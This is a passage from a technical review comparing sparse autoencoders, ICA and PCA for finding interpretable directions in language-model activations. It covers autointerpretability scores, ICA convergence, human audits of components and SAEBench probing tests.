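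1. They took a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They measured the direction's activation on every token and rescaled it to a whole number from 0 to 10.
2. They picked the 20 fragments with the highest activation, showed five of them to GPT-4 along with the activations, and asked for an explanation of when the direction is active.
3. They gave the explanation to GPT-3.5, which predicted the activation on every token of ten other fragments. Five of these were high-scoring fragments and five were random.
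4. The autointerpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations over those 640 tokens.

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a score of 0 means the explanation didn't help. The test includes the high-scoring fragments because 640 tokens of random text would rarely contain a strong activation of a rare feature. GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4 in the third step because scoring requires the predicting model's output probabilities, which OpenAI offered only for GPT-3.5.

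These are the results for the first five latents of an SAE in layer 1, in arbitrary order:

| GPT-4's explanation, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

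A latent with two unrelated meanings got the highest score, so a direction can score well without being monosemantic. The legal latent sounds clear but scored only 0.19. A low score can also result from a poor explanation. In an earlier test, GPT-4 described one latent as responding to dollar signs, but the latent was also active on pound and euro signs. It scored 0.38 and would probably have scored higher with a broader explanation.

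For comparison, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability* that neurons in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL had an average score of 0.147. Bills and colleagues also searched for high-scoring directions. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction to better fit the explanation's predictions, and repeated. The resulting directions had an average score of 0.718. A high score is weak evidence that a direction is one of the network's features, because this search produces directions that are easy to explain whether or not the model uses them.

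### The comparison on Pythia-70M

Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 directions per method in the residual stream. Their SAEs had 1,024 latents, twice the stream's number of dimensions. PCA used as much data as the SAEs. ICA converged more slowly, so they ran it on only about 4 million activations. The other two baselines were random directions and the standard basis, the individual coordinates of the activation vector. For these two, they set negative activations to zero to match the SAEs' non-negative activations.

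ICA did best among the four alternatives, but SAEs were clearly ahead of it in the early layers. The five scores in the table above have a standard deviation of 0.28. If that is typical, an average over 150 directions is uncertain by about 0.045 either way, and two methods must differ by about 0.06 for the difference to be clear. Either ICA or SAEs could therefore be modestly better in layer 4, where they nearly tied.

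The SAEs' lead shrank with depth, possibly because SAEs work less well in later layers. But the scoring also gets harder there, because later features can be more complex and are often easier to describe by what they make the model predict. For example, one latent in the last layer points almost exactly towards the various closing-parenthesis tokens. The text before a closing parenthesis can be a date, an acronym or an ordinary phrase, so GPT-4, which saw only the text, might not have guessed what the latent does.

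Atkinson and Feucht note that neuron scores in GPT-2 XL also fall with depth, which gives some support to the second explanation. If explanations of later layers are generally worse, every method's score moves towards zero and the differences between methods shrink. In that case, the late-layer results are weak evidence that the methods are equally good.

### An earlier test with a different result

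A smaller comparison from the same project, a few months earlier, covered one MLP layer and one residual-stream layer of Pythia-70M, with 40 to 150 directions per method. On the MLP layer, which has 2,048 neurons, SAE latents were the most interpretable, and PCA and ICA directions were no more interpretable than the neurons.

Roughly the first 30 principal components tended to be highly interpretable, which raised PCA's average, while later ones were no more interpretable than neurons. The researchers scored the first directions in each dictionary, which for PCA are the ones with the most variance. If they did the same in the published comparison, PCA's score there comes from its top 150 components out of 512 and is probably higher than the average for all 512 would be.

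In the residual stream, SAE latents scored no higher than the standard basis on the combined set of high-scoring and random fragments. But when the researchers scored the two kinds of fragment separately, the latents beat every baseline on both.

This can happen because some residual-stream coordinates stay high throughout a passage, for example one that consists mostly of numbers. Suppose such a coordinate averages 8 in the high-scoring fragments and 1 in the random ones, with a standard deviation of 1 within each fragment. From an explanation that only mentions numbers and lists, GPT-3.5 can predict 8 for every token of the first group and 1 for every token of the second. The correlation is then

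$$\sqrt{\frac{3.5^2}{3.5^2+1}} \approx 0.96 ,$$

although the predictions are useless for telling one token of a passage from another. A latent that is active on a few tokens per passage gets no such help, since GPT-3.5 has to pick out the right tokens.

The published comparison also used the combined score, and SAEs still scored highest. Better training may be the reason, but the paper doesn't isolate its effect. The standard basis had clearly beaten random directions in the earlier test, but Cunningham and colleagues later found it no more interpretable than random directions. Replacing negative activations with zero may have contributed to this change, but nobody seems to have checked.

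### Random text, thresholds and small dictionaries

Cunningham and colleagues repeated the scoring with random fragments only. All the scores fell, as they had for Bills and colleagues, but SAEs still scored higher than the baselines, most clearly in the early layers. Cunningham and colleagues think this version underestimates SAEs, because a sparse latent has few activations in random text for an explanation to predict.

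The comparison may also be unfair because SAE latents have a threshold and PCA coordinates don't. An SAE latent has a learned bias, which in practice was always negative, so the latent is active only when the projection is large. A PCA coordinate is active on everything to one side of the origin, which includes a lot of interference.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a direction is exactly right. Its feature is active at strength 5 on 5% of tokens, and other features add Gaussian interference with a standard deviation of 1. GPT-3.5 knows precisely when the feature is present. The score still depends on how we turn the projection into an activation:

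| Activation | Correlation with a perfect prediction |
|---|---|
| The signed projection | 0.74 |
| Negative values replaced by zero | 0.85 |
| 2.5 subtracted first, then negative values replaced by zero | 0.92 |

To even this out, Cunningham and colleagues limited how many PCA and ICA directions could be active on one token. They set the limit to the average number of active latents in a 512-latent SAE trained on the same layer. This closed only a small part of the gap.

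The control is probably fairer to ICA than to PCA. ICA's coordinates all have the same variance, so scale gives none of them an advantage when only the largest are kept. PCA's variances differ, so a component with a hundredth of the variance of another needs a value ten times as extreme, relative to its own spread, to be as large. Unless the researchers rescaled the coordinates first, which the paper doesn't mention, most of the coordinates kept would be from the highest-variance components.

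Other results point the same way, however. In the earlier test on the MLP layer, SAE latents without their bias still had a higher combined score than neurons and random directions, and adding a negative bias to random directions made no noticeable difference. The bias did matter on random fragments, where latents were nearly useless without it. A larger study, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), similarly found that SAE latents were much more interpretable than neurons, even when only the most active neurons were counted.

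In the most informative control, SAEs with fewer latents than dimensions had about the same average score as larger ones. Extra latents let an SAE explain more of the variance, but they don't make the average latent easier to explain. ICA's limit of 512 components here therefore does not account for its lower score.

A small SAE has an advantage over ICA that is unrelated to superposition, because it can use all its latents for the features that most reduce its loss, which may be common features with simple meanings. Full-size ICA has to return 512 components, even if the layer has fewer than 512 directions worth finding with ICA. Nobody compared a small SAE with an equally small set of ICA components, selected by kurtosis, for example.

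On MLP activations, many SAE latents were more interpretable than neurons, but many others were dead, particularly beyond the early layers. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half the latents might be active enough to score. The scoring procedure skips any direction whose activation varies in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments, so the SAE averages exclude these inactive latents. PCA and ICA coordinates vary in almost every fragment, so their averages include all of them.

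### The link between kurtosis and interpretability

ICA looks for directions along which activations have heavy-tailed distributions. Cunningham and colleagues tested whether such directions are easier to explain by correlating each SAE latent's interpretability score with the shape of its activation distribution. They used latents from all layers of the residual stream, with dictionaries from half to eight times the number of dimensions.

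The paper reports different correlations in its text and its table. The text gives 0.19 for skew, which measures how lopsided a distribution is, and 0.24 for kurtosis, while the table gives 0.20 and 0.15. The table also gives −0.09 for the mean and 0.02 for the variance. Either way, the relationship is weak. Kurtosis would account for about 6% of the variation in scores using the text's figure, or about 2% using the table's.

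Cunningham and colleagues explain the link using the reasoning behind ICA, which is that mixtures of features look more Gaussian than single features. They think this also explains why ICA was the best of the alternatives. That is possible, but they reported the correlation only among SAE latents, not among ICA components.

Rarity alone raises kurtosis, so the correlation could also arise largely because rare latents are slightly easier to explain.

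Liu and Han suggest that heavy-tailed ICA components are easier to explain because they depend on less context. For each component, they took the examples where it was strongly active, cut away the earlier text, and counted how many tokens they had to keep (up to 11) for the component to stay among the 15 strongest with the same sign. Components with higher kurtosis needed fewer tokens, with a rank correlation between −0.41 and −0.50 in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B.

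One component, for example, has a kurtosis of 298 and responds to the word "after", which is enough to activate it on its own. Another has a kurtosis of 23 and responds when a section heading repeats the form of an earlier one, which takes almost eight tokens on average. A reader shown five short fragments would identify the first component immediately but could easily miss the second. Liu and Han claim only a correlation. If they are right, part of the link between kurtosis and interpretability comes from how people and language models write explanations, rather than from heavy-tailed directions being better features.

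### What could have changed the ranking

Judging by the controls, the missing threshold on PCA and ICA coordinates probably lowered their scores a little. Their arbitrary signs, a problem SAE latents can't have, could have lowered the scores more. The procedure explains a direction's highest activations, which are all on one side. If an ICA component responds to citations on one side and to nothing in particular on the other, its score depends on which sign the software happened to return. Liu and Han choose the side with the strongest example before they label a component, but Cunningham and colleagues don't describe a step like this. Without one, about half of ICA's one-sided components would have the wrong sign, and their scores could be close to zero.

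The small ICA sample is a less convincing explanation. By the paper's figures, ICA was fitted on about 4 million activations and the SAEs were trained on 5 to 50 million, though one of the researchers later said the SAEs had 10 to 50 times as much data. But Liu and Han fitted ICA with 1 million activations per layer, in models with more dimensions than Pythia-70M. More data would mainly help with rare features. A feature active on one token in 100,000 appears about 40 times in 4 million tokens, which is very few for estimating a fourth moment. However, ICA has at most 512 components and would probably use few of them on features that rare.

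A bigger worry is that the ICA fits may not have converged. Cunningham and colleagues could not find a working GPU version, so they ran the standard FastICA from the Python library scikit-learn on CPUs. Liu and Han describe this as an unoptimised baseline. When Liu and Han ran their own implementation on the same amount of raw GPT-2 Small activations, every component settled within the iteration limit in only 2 of 12 layers. In 4 more layers, at least 95% of components did, so a fit that fails the strict test can still contain mostly stable directions. In the other 6 layers, more than 5% of components had not settled by the limit.

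Pythia-70M is a different model, and the 2023 paper doesn't report whether ICA converged on it. If ICA had the same trouble converging there, some of the directions labelled ICA were unfinished estimates, and the comparison understates how well ICA can do. Later work fitted ICA much better. PCA doesn't have this problem because it has an exact solution, and it had as much data as the SAEs. The evidence for SAEs' lead over PCA in the early layers is therefore stronger than the evidence for their lead over ICA.

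The scorer favours some kinds of pattern over others. It works token by token on short fragments, so it suits latents that are active on a few recognisable words. According to Liu and Han, ICA components are often active across a range of related tokens. Predicting where such a component is active requires getting many moderate values right. GPT-4 also had trouble with patterns that depend on the previous or next token instead of the current one. These limits probably help SAEs, although the combined score partly offsets this advantage by rewarding directions whose activations stay high throughout a passage.

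Explanations that are too broad can also score well. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a latent that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the explanation is just that the latent responds to "stop", and the ten test fragments contain ten active tokens and one "stop" in another context. Marking all eleven as active still gives a correlation of about 0.95. This also helps latents tied to particular words, since ten short fragments contain few cases that would reveal the error.

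*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) raises a more basic doubt about the explanations. It audited those that GPT-4 wrote for GPT-2 XL neurons, and the results were discouraging even for the top 0.6% of neurons. The audit also tested whether a neuron carries the concept in its explanation, by swapping in its activation from another input and checking whether the model's behaviour changed as expected. Bills and colleagues ran a similar test, replacing a neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measuring the effect on the output. They considered this a better standard than the correlation, but mostly used the correlation because it takes much less compute. They found the correlation a reasonable substitute, and human judges preferred the explanations that scored well on it.

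OpenAI acknowledged that the explanations cover only the text that activates a neuron, not the neuron's effects on later computation. A neuron active on full stops might be causing the model to capitalise the next word, or it might be counting sentences. In either case it would get the same explanation and score. The 2023 scores for PCA, ICA and SAE directions have the same limitation, and Cunningham and colleagues ran a separate patching experiment to find which directions the model uses.

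## What changed when ICA was fitted properly?

The 2023 comparison left open whether ICA finds worse directions than an SAE or whether the ICA fits were unfinished. The same scikit-learn version of FastICA had given clear results on simpler data, namely word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word in a vocabulary.

### ICA on word embeddings

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, fitted ICA to 300-dimensional embeddings and found that a few components describe most of a word's meaning. The vector for "ferrari", for example, has large values on a component for cars and another for Italian things.

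The comparison used the five words with the highest values on each component, plus an unrelated "intruder" word. The score is the average distance from the intruder to the five words, divided by the average distance among the five. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) also uses these two averages. A score of 1 means the top words are no closer to each other than to the intruder. ICA scored 1.57, PCA 1.13, and varimax, an older rotation method, 1.26. All three start from whitened data and differ only by a rotation, which leaves distances unchanged, so ICA's lead comes entirely from which words it puts at the top of each component.

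Yamagiwa and colleagues also fitted ICA separately to embeddings in seven languages. Many components had a counterpart in every language, such as those for first names, plants, and ships and the sea. They found similar matches between word embeddings and 100,000 token vectors from BERT, an early language model. PCA components matched much less well. This is good evidence that ICA finds structure in the data, since a chance result of one fit would not reappear in another language.

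But the match is only partial. When the researchers used the paired components to translate English words, the top answer was right 19% of the time with ICA and 1% with PCA. A mapping fitted to known translations got 85%. ICA was not comparable to the supervised baselines on the original embeddings, although the researchers describe it that way. Even on a second collection, already aligned across languages, ICA reached 43% and both baselines more than 78%. ICA matched or beat one of the two baselines only after the researchers randomly distorted the embeddings. Pairing the components also required known translations.

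Musil and Mareček (2022) gave people an intruder test in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*. They fitted 512 components and tested both ends of each, giving 1,024 word groups. Three annotators picked out the intruder in 42% of the groups for ICA and 31% for the original coordinates, compared with 20% expected from guessing. If annotators always succeed on meaningful groups and guess on the rest, about 27% of ICA's groups are meaningful, compared with 14% for the original coordinates. Most ICA components had a clear meaning at only one end, so 27% of the groups corresponds to roughly half the components.

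Musil and Mareček tested PCA only with GPT-3.5 as the judge. GPT-3.5 found 467 intruders for ICA, 292 for the original coordinates and 274 for PCA. They suggest that PCA packs as much information as possible into its first components and leaves mostly noise in the rest. That fits the earlier result on Pythia-70M, where only about the first 30 principal components were easy to interpret.

*Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) questions this use of ICA because its classic applications are to continuous signals such as sound, and embeddings are not continuous in that way. This shouldn't matter for FastICA, which uses only the distribution of the samples and ignores their order. ICA also needs at least as many samples as components, as the same paper points out, and in practice it needs far more.

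### Fitting ICA to language model activations

*ICA Lens*, Liu and Han's June 2026 preprint, applies ICA to every layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. No other group appears to have replicated it or published a reply yet.

A few tokens in a language model have activation vectors far longer than the rest. If one token in 1,000 has a vector 100 times as long as the others, these rare tokens contribute ten times as much to the total squared length as all the other tokens together. The whitening step then mostly adjusts for them. Liu and Han therefore divide each activation vector by its own length before fitting.

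Scaling each vector to unit length makes each coefficient depend on what else is active, which violates ICA's assumption of independence. For example, a feature active alone at strength 3 has a normalised strength of 1. If an orthogonal feature is also active at strength 4, the vector has length 5 and the normalised strengths are 0.6 and 0.8. The feature directions don't change, though. The model also rescales the residual stream before each block uses it, so losing the original lengths may not matter much.

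The other difficulty is the stopping rule. FastICA stops when every component turns by less than a threshold between steps. The threshold is $10^{-4}$, or about 0.8 degrees in the usual implementation, and a single oscillating component out of 768 can make the whole layer fail. Liu and Han keep this rule where it succeeds, and otherwise accept a layer if 95% of its components meet the threshold. They mark the rest as unstable.

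If a layer still fails, they halve the number of components and try again, down to a minimum of 16. Standard FastICA reduces the number of components by keeping only the principal components with the most variance. Halving therefore discards any feature that lies mainly in low-variance directions, which partly brings back PCA's bias toward high-variance directions.

The table shows how many of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers passed.

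| Activations | Raw, strict rule | Normalised, strict rule | Raw, 95% rule | Normalised, 95% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

At 1 million activations, the number of accepted layers rose from 2 to 10. Normalisation accounts for six of the eight extra layers, and the looser rule for the other two. At 100,000 activations, the unmodified method already had seven accepted layers, and normalisation didn't change that number. Results improved at most sample sizes, but the rise from 2 to 10 is one of the largest differences in the table.

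Convergence also doesn't show that the directions are right. Normalised fits passed the convergence test on nine layers with only 1,000 activations, which is very little data for 768 dimensions. If the data were pure Gaussian noise, a direction pointing at one of the 1,000 samples would have an excess kurtosis of about 590. ICA could converge on directions like this, which would be useless on new text. With 1 million samples, the excess kurtosis would be only about 0.6 in 768 dimensions and about 5 in Gemma's 2,304.

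Halving seems to have affected Gemma most. The audit described below includes 47 random components from Gemma's residual stream, all with index numbers below 900. This would be extremely unlikely if most layers had 2,304 components, so most of the Gemma fits in the paper probably had 1,152 or fewer. A later release, *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b*, lists all 2,304 components for each of the 26 layers, with exactly 50 iterations per layer. It gives no convergence figures, so it is unclear whether the fitting improved or the standard for accepting a fit changed.

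### Are ICA directions less Gaussian than SAE directions?

Liu and Han projected the normalised activations onto random directions, the decoder directions of public SAEs, and ICA's reading directions, and measured the excess kurtosis of each projection. In all three models, it was close to zero for random directions, clearly higher for SAE directions, and highest for ICA directions. Their project page, *Independent Component Analysis for LLM activations*, makes the slightly weaker claim that it is typically higher for ICA directions than for SAE directions.

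The difference between SAE and random directions is more informative than ICA's high kurtosis, which mainly confirms that the algorithm worked. The SAEs found heavy-tailed directions without being trained to, as the theory linking sparsity to fourth moments predicts.

The comparison between ICA and SAEs is not like for like. An SAE's decoder column is a writing direction, whereas ICA's scores come from reading directions, which can cancel interference from other features. The earlier example with $g_1=(1,0)$ and $g_2=(0.6,0.8)$ shows how much this matters. The reading direction for $g_1$ isolates its coefficient, which has an excess kurtosis of 7. A projection onto $g_1$ itself gives $a_1+0.6\,a_2$, with an excess kurtosis of only

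$$\frac{0.07\,(1+0.6^4)}{\big(0.1\,(1+0.6^2)\big)^2}\approx 4.3 .$$

A method that had found both features perfectly would get 7 or 4.3 depending on which of its directions we used.

A fairer comparison would pair ICA's writing directions with the SAE decoder, or its reading directions with the SAE encoder. Using the SAE latents' actual activations might reverse the order. A latent that is 1 on one token in 1,000 and 0 on all others has an excess kurtosis of about 995, far higher than that of most ICA components.

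### How much context does a component need?

Liu and Han define a component's effective receptive field as the number of tokens it needs to stay among the 15 strongest components. They average this number over the component's strongest example and all others with the same sign and at least half the score, usually about 20 examples in total. The effective receptive field fell as kurtosis rose.

In early layers, most components depend only on the token itself. Later layers have more components that depend on context, but many local ones remain. The components that depend on the most context are often most common in the middle layers.

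A short story with four uses of the word "bank" shows the effect of this context. In GPT-2 Small's embedding layer, all four have the same components, because the embedding depends only on the word. In later layers, "the grassy bank" has components for water and for sitting or crouching. The last use comes at the end of "first a bank with counters, accounts, and vaults, then a bank". Its components in layer 10 still include ones for investment, which is reasonable because the story explains only afterwards that this one is a bank of earth, and the model's activations at a word don't depend on later text.

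The measure has some weaknesses. Cutting the text to one token makes that token the first in its sequence, and models often process first tokens unusually. The top-15 cutoff is also stricter for models with more components.

More seriously, the cutoff may produce part of the negative correlation with kurtosis. All ICA coordinates have the same variance, so a component with high kurtosis tends to have larger peak scores. In the published examples, a score of around 1 to 2 puts a component near rank 15. The component for "after", which scores 22, could lose 90% of its score when the context is cut and still be close to the top 15, while a component that peaks at 7 could lose only about 70%. High-kurtosis components would therefore seem to need less context even if removing it weakened all components by the same proportion. Requiring each component to keep a fixed share of its original score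 would avoid this.

### Can people label the components?

For the human audit, Liu and Han randomly drew 50 converged components per model. Expert annotators looked at each component's strongest examples and proposed a label. They then wrote sentences that should activate the component and similar ones that should not.

A component labelled "gaming language" scored 21.5 on a sentence of advice to teammates in a video game, but only 0.2 on a sentence with nearly the same grammar about leaving before dinner. Another component scored −16.0 (the sign is arbitrary) on a formal reference to the paper *Attention Is All You Need*, but 0.1 on an ordinary sentence about who wrote it. Tests like these can expose a label that is too broad, a problem the 2023 scoring method often missed.

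Of the 150 components, 127 got a label with high confidence, 8 with medium and 7 with low. The other 8 had no clear meaning. About 65 components respond mainly to particular words or surface forms, such as a semicolon or the letter Z. Others respond to phrases, topics, or repetition of something much earlier in the text.

A second expert then tested the 127 high-confidence labels with new prompts, and judged 121 supported and 6 partly supported. However, this expert had seen the original labels and could be generous. For example, the label "Scientific research, Citation" scored 9 out of 10, even though the suggested revision was far narrower, covering only the full stop after a title in a reference list.

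The published list of components allows a more direct check of how kurtosis relates to interpretability than the 2023 study, which measured kurtosis only for SAE latents. Ten of the 150 components have an excess kurtosis below 1.5, meaning ICA failed to make them clearly non-Gaussian, and only one of these got a high-confidence label. Of the other 140, 126 did. High kurtosis doesn't guarantee that people can explain a component. One Gemma component has a kurtosis of 75 and is active on apostrophes, but the annotators could not work out which ones. The annotators could see each component's kurtosis while they worked, which may have influenced their confidence.

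The audit shows that most converged ICA components are interpretable by this standard. It can't show that they are more interpretable than SAE latents, or even than random directions, because Liu and Han did not audit either in the same way. A careful annotator with many examples and unlimited test prompts might find a label for most directions. A fair test would mix ICA, SAE and random directions and hide each direction's source from the annotators. Hugging Face hosts ICA fits for all three models and the larger Qwen 3.5 9B, so the materials for this test exist.

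### Do ICA and SAEs find the same directions?

For each ICA component, Liu and Han found the decoder direction with the highest absolute cosine in a public SAE for the same layer. They correctly used ICA's writing directions for this comparison. The table gives the results for the audited components. The last column is a rough estimate of the best match a random direction would have in a dictionary of similar size.

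| Model | Lowest | Median | Highest | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.09–0.10 |

The typical component is much closer to an SAE direction than chance would predict, but the lowest matches are no better than chance. This estimate of chance assumes that directions are spread evenly over the space. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so two unrelated directions that both follow the high-variance ones would overlap more than the estimate predicts. The paper has no random baseline that accounts for this.

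A cosine of 0.43 is hard to interpret. An equal mixture of five orthogonal SAE directions would have a cosine of $1/\sqrt5\approx0.45$ with each, so the typical ICA component could be a mixture of several features that the SAE separates. It could also be a single feature that the SAE has split into narrower ones. The component for "after" has a cosine of only 0.44 with its nearest SAE latent, but that latent is the most active one on the component's top example, so the two seem to detect the same thing.

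Liu and Han conclude that ICA also exposes directions that no single SAE latent captures well. Some of these may be poor ICA components. The components with the lowest matches in Gemma and Qwen both have an excess kurtosis of 1 or less and a low-confidence label. GPT-2's lowest-matching component is a better candidate for something the SAE missed, since it responds clearly to the word "water" and its nearest SAE latent is inactive on that word.

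Close matches between ICA components and SAE latents can help check the SAE labels. A Gemma latent publicly labelled "positive affirmations and encouragement" is close to an ICA component labelled "female-centered narrative". The latent's activation was 99.5 on a sentence about a woman who is passionate about books, travel and beauty. Changing the woman to a man reduced it to 77, and changing the hobbies to cars, football and video games reduced it to 41. Liu and Han take this as support for the label about women. But the hobbies made a bigger difference than the gender, so the latent may respond to a style of personal profile, and neither label looks quite right.

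### Single tokens and longer spans

ICA components and SAE latents also seem to differ in how their activations spread over a text. One ICA component from layer 6 of GPT-2 Small responds to finance. It is active around "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash" in a sentence about visiting a bank, and stays near zero in a sentence about a library. The strongest SAE latents on the bank sentence mostly peak at one token or a short span. Liu and Han suggest that ICA is better at following a topic through a passage, while SAEs pick out specific events.

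The evidence is a few plots of the same sentence in three models. The comparison has the same problem as the 2023 scores, because the SAE sets weak responses to zero and ICA does not. Some of ICA's smoothness could disappear if its small scores were also set to zero, and the SAE's encoder might look smoother before its threshold is applied. Counting how many neighbouring tokens stay above a matched threshold, over many texts, would show how much of the difference remains.

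### More components from different texts

A properly fitted ICA still returns at most $d$ components. *Future projects*, a list of possible follow-up work, suggests fitting ICA to several kinds of text and comparing the components. This makes sense in theory because most features for recipes or computer code are never active in a collection of legal documents, so the number of features in the data is closer to the number of dimensions. The data then comes closer to meeting the conditions for standard ICA, and the fits could together find more than $d$ features. It would be difficult to decide whether two similar components from different texts are one feature or two, because the whitening differs between collections and can slightly change the direction of the same feature.

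The approach would be practical only if ICA still needs few computing resources on larger models. The current software holds all of a layer's activations in memory at once, which becomes a limit for models with around 27 billion parameters.

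## Which directions predict concepts and change the model's behaviour?

Interpretability scores depend partly on who writes the explanation. Researchers can avoid this by measuring how well a set of directions reproduces the activations, how few directions it takes to predict a concept such as the topic of a news article, and how the model's output changes after an edit along one of them.

Only some of these tests are relevant to faithfulness, because a concept can be easy to predict from the activations even if no later layer uses it.

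| Test | What researchers change | What they measure | Evidence on faithfulness | ICA tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | The whole activation vector | Next-token loss | For the dictionary as a whole | No |
| Sparse probing | Nothing | Accuracy of a probe | None | Yes |
| Targeted probe perturbation | A few coordinates | Accuracy of several probes | Little | Yes |
| Patching and swapping | A few coordinates, using values from another input | The model's predictions | Direct | No |
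| Steering | The position along one direction | The text the model writes | Partial | No |

### Reconstructing the activations

PCA gives the best possible reconstruction only among methods that use the same set of directions for every input. An SAE can use different directions for each input, which helps a lot when features are sparse. Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions and 1,000 orthogonal features of equal variance, each active on 1% of tokens. Any ten fixed directions capture only 1% of the variance, but an SAE with one latent for each feature can reproduce every vector with an average of ten active.

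*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with eight tests for SAEs, includes a PCA baseline that keeps every component. This baseline reconstructs the activations perfectly, but its L0 is about equal to their dimension. Any rotation of the axes would do the same, so perfect reconstruction alone is not evidence that the directions are features.

SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly, and even a small squared error can remove information the model uses. To measure the effect, researchers replace the activations with their reconstructions and run the rest of the model. When Cunningham and colleagues did this in layer 2 of Pythia-70M, perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss, so the loss rose by $\ln(40/25)\approx0.47$. This is a large increase for one layer, and it made the model as uncertain as if it were choosing among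 40 equally likely tokens instead of 25. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that their dictionaries did not capture all the information in the layer, and suggested training SAEs to preserve the model's outputs instead of its activations.

Later work usually reports the loss recovered,

$$\frac{H^*-H_0}{H_{\text{orig}}-H_0},$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss, $H^*$ is the loss with reconstructed activations, and $H_0$ is the loss when all the activations are set to zero. A score of 1 means the substitution did no harm. Scores are often close to 1 because setting a whole layer to zero is so destructive. If it raised the loss of Pythia-70M to 10, for example, the 2023 SAE would have a score of 0.93, despite the large rise in perplexity.

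SAEs have improved since then. In Karvonen and colleagues' comparison on Gemma 2 2B, the original ReLU design recovered the least loss. BatchTopK recovered the most when fewer than 100 latents were active, and most of the newer designs were about equal between 100 and 500. Larger dictionaries recovered more loss than smaller ones. But the errors are still substantial. For example, the 2026 TopK SAE left about 17% of the squared length of Pythia-160M's activations unexplained.

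Loss recovered is evidence about a dictionary as a whole. If the model predicts text as well from the reconstructions as from the original activations, the reconstructions contain the information needed to predict that text, but individual latents could still mix features. Matryoshka SAEs recovered slightly less loss than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs but did better on most tests of whether latents separate concepts.

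### Predicting a concept from a few coordinates

Sparse probing needs labelled texts, such as news articles sorted by topic. To test a dictionary on world news, Karvonen and colleagues compute each latent's average activation over each article. They rank the latents by how much this average differs between world news and other articles. They then train a logistic regression, a linear classifier, on only the top $k$ latents and measure its accuracy on new articles.

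The benchmark has 35 such tasks, drawn from news, biographies, product reviews, parliamentary proceedings in several languages, and computer code. Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts of up to 128 tokens.

A probe on the whole residual stream of Pythia-1B was 94% accurate. A linear probe on all the principal components, or on a full set of ICA components, would have exactly the same information, so the limit on $k$ is essential. With this limit, sparse probing measures how well a method concentrates the information in a few coordinates.

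Karvonen and colleagues fitted their PCA baseline to 200 million activations. The SAEs' lead over this baseline grew substantially as $k$ rose from 1 to 5. The researchers take this as a sign that SAEs may be especially good at capturing concepts that need several latents. All the SAEs also clearly beat another baseline, the raw coordinates of Gemma 2 2B's layer 12, which had an accuracy of only 0.65. The differences among the SAEs were small and noisy.

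Liu and Han added ICA to this test. They used two layers each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, and averaged the results over the benchmark's eight default datasets. ICA was competitive with public SAEs and consistently better than PCA. It also outperformed ITDA, a sparse-coding method that needs little training, and the small inner dictionaries of Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma. A small dictionary alone therefore doesn't explain ICA's success. But accuracies in this test fall within a narrow range, so being competitive with SAEs is a fairly weak result.

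Liu and Han split each signed ICA or PCA score $s$ into two non-negative coordinates,

$$f^+=\max(s,0),\qquad f^-=\max(-s,0).$$

Splitting each component into its positive and negative parts doubles the number of available coordinates, to at most 1,536 for GPT-2 Small and 4,608 for Gemma 2 2B. The probe still uses only $k$ of them, but splitting before averaging also preserves information. Suppose a component scores $+5$ on half of a text's tokens and $-5$ on the other half. Its average is zero, the same as for a component that is never active, but its positive and negative parts each have an average size of 2.5. The PCA components were split too, so the split does not explain why ICA beat PCA. It may have helped ICA keep up with the SAEs, and it makes the PCA results hard to compare with those of Karvonen and colleagues, who used the components without splitting them.

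The benchmark's ranking of coordinates could explain some of ICA's lead over PCA. It compares differences between class averages in raw units, which favours coordinates with a large variance. Suppose one principal component has a standard deviation of 10 within each class and class averages that differ by 2, while another has a standard deviation of 1 and a difference of 1.5. The benchmark ranks the first component higher, but if the scores are Gaussian within each class and the classes are equally common, the first predicts the class with 54% accuracy and the second with 77%. ICA's components all have the same variance over tokens, so this problem affects them much less. Unless Liu and Han rescaled the PCA scores, the test may underrate PCA. Dividing each difference by the coordinate's standard deviation would settle this.

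The labels also apply to whole texts, and averaging over a text favours coordinates that stay active throughout it. This test would therefore favour ICA components if they follow topics through a passage, as Liu and Han's plots suggest. An SAE latent for one informative word could be correct every time it is active and still miss every article that lacks the word. Tasks that label individual tokens, such as parts of speech, might produce a different ranking.

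### Removing a concept from a probe

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) goes a step further by editing the activations. Karvonen and colleagues train a separate probe for each class in a dataset, such as five professions in a collection of short biographies. They then find the latents most relevant to one class, set them to zero, and measure how much each probe's accuracy falls. If $\Delta_{ij}$ is the fall in the accuracy of the probe for class $j$ after removing the latents for class $i$, the score is

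$$S = \underset{i=j}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\Delta_{ij} \;-\; \underset{i\neq j}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\Delta_{ij}.$$

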